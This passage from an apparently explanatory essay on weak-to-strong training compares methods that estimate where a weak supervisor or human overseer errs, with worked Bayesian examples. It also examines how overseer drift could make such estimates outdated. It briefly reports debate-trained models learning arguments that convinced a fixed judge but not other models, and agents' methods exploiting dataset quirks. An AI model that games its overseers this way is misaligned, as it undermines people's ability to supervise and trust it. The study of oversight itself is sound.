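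With background knowledge, the supervisor's error rate fell from 32.4% to 25.1% and the student's fell from 17.4% to 15.2%, so the student's error rate rose from 54% to 61% of the supervisor's. The student might have copied a larger share of the remaining mistakes, or some questions might have been too hard for it under any labels. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. By the break-even condition above, background knowledge would have raised the student's error rate only if the ratio had risen above about 69%.

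The help may have improved the student so little because it came from an untuned copy of the student itself. The student trained on unaided labels already outscored the assisted supervisor by almost eight points, so many of the corrected labels were probably on questions it would have got right anyway. A person with a test suite could correct labels on questions the student gets wrong, which should help the student more.

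Results from other experiments fall in a similar range. When Agrawal's team had small models vote on ARC science questions, the labels improved by three points and the student by two. In the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics, adding a critic closed a little under half of the gap between the student's best accuracy and the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

One of the four methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand trained the student to write critiques for its supervisor. Its PGR was at most 0.23, the highest that any of the four reached. But the supervisor had only half a billion parameters, and a person might benefit far more from a good critique.

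### Methods that learn where the labeller goes wrong

The largest reported gains in weak-to-strong training come from better ways of using the labels. The automated agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They could compare hundreds of ideas because they used the same labels for each one, so such a search needs a labeller that never changes.

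One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong. The task is to say which of two chat replies, A or B, is better, and the method works as follows:

1. It asks the untrained strong model for its own preference, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. With three wordings and two orders, that gives six opinions on each pair.
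2. For each pair it records how confident the weak supervisor was, how strongly the strong model leaned on average, how much its six opinions varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. It fits a map from these four features to the supervisor's error rates, meaning how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. It has no correct answers, so it chooses the map that makes the supervisor's actual labels most probable, given the strong model's opinions.
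4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's opinion with the supervisor's label, giving more weight to the label where the map rates the supervisor as reliable.
5. It trains the student on the combined labels, puts the student's opinions in place of the untrained model's, and repeats the fitting. It does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks B. The map estimates that on pairs like this one the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is

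$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.54$$

The supervisor's objection has weakened the case for A but not overturned it. If both rates in the map had been 50%, the objection would have left the probability unchanged at 70%.

This method's half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was within the noise. The researchers blame step 1, saying the production model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. That explanation fits the arithmetic, because a strong model that gives every pair a 50% chance provides no independent check on the supervisor. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the dataset and models on which the agents found them. The result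 is a warning about transfer in general, but the trial did not examine what happens when a human overseer changes.

The small network in *Trust Functions*, described earlier, instead learns to recognize a supervisor's mistakes from other questions whose answers are known. It scores each answer using the weak model's last-layer activations at the answer's final word. The student then trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

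In the earlier example, the student reached 74.7% with unfiltered labels and 80.9% with filtered labels, against a ceiling of 81.2%. Across eight teacher-student pairings on these tasks, training on filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five pairings and better results in one.

The benefit was smaller in competition mathematics, where a teacher that solved 4.3% of the problems taught an 8-billion-parameter student. The student scored 18.9% before training, 26.0% after training on the teacher's unfiltered answers, 26.6% after training on filtered ones, and 27.4% after training on problems with correct answers. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the teacher's answers without filtering them.

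Even with a frozen teacher, the network's knowledge is limited to one kind of task. It carried over from one multiple-choice dataset to another, but less well when the answer format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess moves.

### Why the map may go out of date

Both methods assume that the same signals keep predicting the labeller's mistakes in the same way. This holds for a frozen model as long as the questions stay similar, but probably not for a person who learns or drifts while working. The claim about people is an inference, since neither study used a supervisor that changes.

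Suppose a person replaces the supervisor in the example of the two chat replies. Early in the project, she picks B 40% of the time when A is really better. Halfway through, she learns to judge such pairs, and that rate falls to 10%. If nothing else changes, when she picks B, the chance that A is better should be 54% in the first half and 23% in the second. But the method fits one map to all her labels. With equal numbers of labels from each half, it would find an average rate of 25% and give A a 42% chance throughout. That is too low for her early labels and too high for her later ones, so the method would give her judgement too little weight after it had improved.

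Drift does damage in the opposite direction. Suppose she starts to favour the more polished reply, in this case A, and the rate at which she picks A when B is better rises from 20% to 50%. A map fitted to her earlier labels would convert her choice of A into an 88% chance that A is better, when the true figure would be 74%. Both figures assume that she still picks A 60% of the time when A is better. The student would train on labels that are far too certain.

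Repeating the fit, as the method already does, would not fix this, because the strong model's opinions change between rounds but the supervisor's labels do not. A developer could add each label's date to the features, which would let the map follow gradual change. Sudden changes would still be hard to detect, and the estimate would still depend on the strong model's opinions being informative.

A trust function is harder to apply to people for a more basic reason, which is that nobody can read a reviewer's activations. The developer would have to use outward signs, such as how long the reviewer spent, how confident she claimed to be, or whether she ran a test. The meaning of those signs can change as she gains experience. Spending two minutes on a code change may suggest carelessness in her first week and expertise in her tenth.

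A frozen judge's errors can also change if the AI that advises it changes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained small models to argue before a fixed language-model judge. The models that argued without an opponent began to repeat themselves and use arguments that convinced that judge but not other models. Because the judge now faced a new kind of misleading argument, a map of its errors fitted before the training would not cover its later mistakes. Models trained in debate used more evidence from the text, so the form of help may affect how quickly such a map becomes outdated.

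To keep the map current, the developer could have overseers label planted items with known answers throughout the project and refit the map as their accuracy changed. Li and Cai give a rough idea of how many correct labels this might take. In a simulation, they counted the correct labels needed to tell whether training on each supervisor's labels would help, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake across the group. As the group grew from 2 to 256 supervisors, the number stayed at about 100 to 110 when the supervisors were identical but rose from 175 to 749 when they were unrelated.

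An overseer at different stages of a project resembles such a group. If she changes slowly, her successive versions are nearly copies of each other, and they should need little extra checking. If a new assistant or a new rule changes her judgement abruptly, her new version is closer to an unrelated supervisor. The simulation used linear students, so the growth in the amount of checking is more informative than the exact numbers. If nobody can check the work, there are no correct labels to plant. *Trust Functions* handles a milder form of this problem by learning on easier mathematics and applying the result to competition problems, which assumes that the signs of a mistake are the same in both.

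Some methods should be less affected. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes a way to identify which of several weak models give reliable supervision when the data changes. This addresses a related problem, but the supervisors are still models.

Another of the automated researchers' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies less on the labels. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels then determine which end of that direction means "better" and how much weight each training example gets. A later stage adjusts the student for confidence and consistency without using any labels. An overseer's judgments would have to drift severely to reverse the direction, though smaller drift could still distort the weights. Because the method relies so little on the details of her labels,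 it would probably also gain little if she became a better judge.
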